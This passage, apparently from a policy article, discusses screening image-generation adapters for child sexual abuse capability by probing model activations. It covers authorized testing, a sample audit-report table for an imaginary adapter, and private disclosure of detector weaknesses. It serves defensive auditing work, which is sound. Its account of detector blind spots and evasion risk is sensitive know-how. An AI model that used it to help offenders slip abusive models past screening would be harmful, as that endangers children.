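It is unclear whether any platform had adopted non-generative screening by December 2026. Suriyakumar and colleagues wrote that some organizations might start to deploy Gaussian probing with Thorn, but named none. In July 2026, Zewe described screening by platforms only as a possible use. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announced a new tool, but it detects CSAM itself rather than auditing models.

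### Whether authorized testers should have the last word

The case for relying on internal evidence is partly practical. Authorized testers could not generate images from hundreds of thousands of new adapters a month, and every test would create more illegal images. Testing by generation can also miss abilities that the chosen prompts don't bring out.

Generation provides direct evidence, whereas a probe's error rates are estimates from earlier models and may become wrong as people change how they train adapters. Thorn wants public-private partnerships that make lawful testing possible. The UK government took the same view when it sought the power to authorize testers in the 2026 Act.

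Whether internal evidence is enough depends on the decision. A platform can reasonably refuse an adapter based on internal evidence and metadata, because refusal is a limited penalty and the platform can reverse a mistake. For a criminal charge, or a public finding that a major base model can produce prohibited output, authorized testers should generate images where the law allows it and use probes to decide what to test first.

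Testers should also check some models that the probe did not flag. Choosing these at random would be inefficient because, in the platform example with 85% recall, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged adapters would contain, on average, only 0.15 of the 15 that the probe missed. Testers would probably find more by sampling just below the threshold and following up user reports about low-scoring adapters.

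### What a test report should contain

Developers currently publish little about such tests. Kale and colleagues looked for model or system cards, the standard summaries of a model's properties and tests, for 14 widely used image and video generators. They found cards for nine, and only those for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 reported an evaluation for CSAM. The other developers may have run tests without publishing them.

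A report on an adapter should give enough detail for another tester to repeat the reading and judge the score. The entries below are for an imaginary SDXL adapter:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Capability claimed | Someone trained this adapter directly on CSAM (Category 2c) |
| Model version | Hashes of the adapter and its base model |
| States read | Mid-block activations, averaged over 30 steps and 512 noise arrays, with no prompt and no decoding |
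| Proxies and positives | No proxies; tested on 34 specialized adapters from 20 families, held by an authorized body |
| Recall | 34 of 34; lower 95% bound 92% if all are independent, 86% if only the families are |
| False positives, ordinary adapters | 20 of 2,000, or 1.0%; upper 95% bound 1.5% |
| False positives, adult adapters | 12 of 600, or 2.0%; upper 95% bound 3.2%; some labels may be wrong |
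| Threshold | 0.95, fixed before the test; used only to hold files |
| Result | 0.97; about a 3% probability of specialization if 1 in 1,000 uploads is specialized |
| Not tested | Use with other adapters, merged versions, changes to the text encoder |

The result row assumes that the training data contains equal numbers of specialized and lawful adapters. Without the probability, a reader could mistake a score of 0.97 for 97% certainty.

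For a base model, the report should also name each harmless pair, state how often the probe detected it, and explain why the tester expected the result to carry over to the prohibited pair. If nobody has measured recall on the prohibited pair, it should be listed as "unknown".

Publishing the full report could help offenders find models without safeguards, a concern that Kale and colleagues raise about model cards and that Civitai also raised with Thorn. A sensible compromise is to give the full report to the platform, the regulator and any authorized tester, and to publish a version that includes the claim, the error rates and the limits but doesn't identify the file.

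### Why researchers report weaknesses privately first

Offenders can exploit a weakness in a detector as soon as someone publishes it, and the weakness may affect every platform that uses the same method. Repairs can be slow because developers may have to retrain the classifier on specialized adapters that only authorized bodies hold. In the meantime, any abusive adapter the detector misses can spread beyond the platform's reach.

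Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore ask researchers to send them vulnerabilities privately. A report should describe the weakness and its immediate impact, include a working demonstration, say whether a fix exists, and give any plans to publish. The team promises to help with a fix and encourages publication once all current users have it.

Secrecy is also risky, because a platform that doesn't know about a weakness will trust low scores too much. The policy sets no deadline for a fix, so a serious problem could stay private for a long time. The team could reduce that risk by immediately telling every platform that uses the detector which results have become unreliable. It could also publish the revised error rates while withholding the method until the fix is in place.
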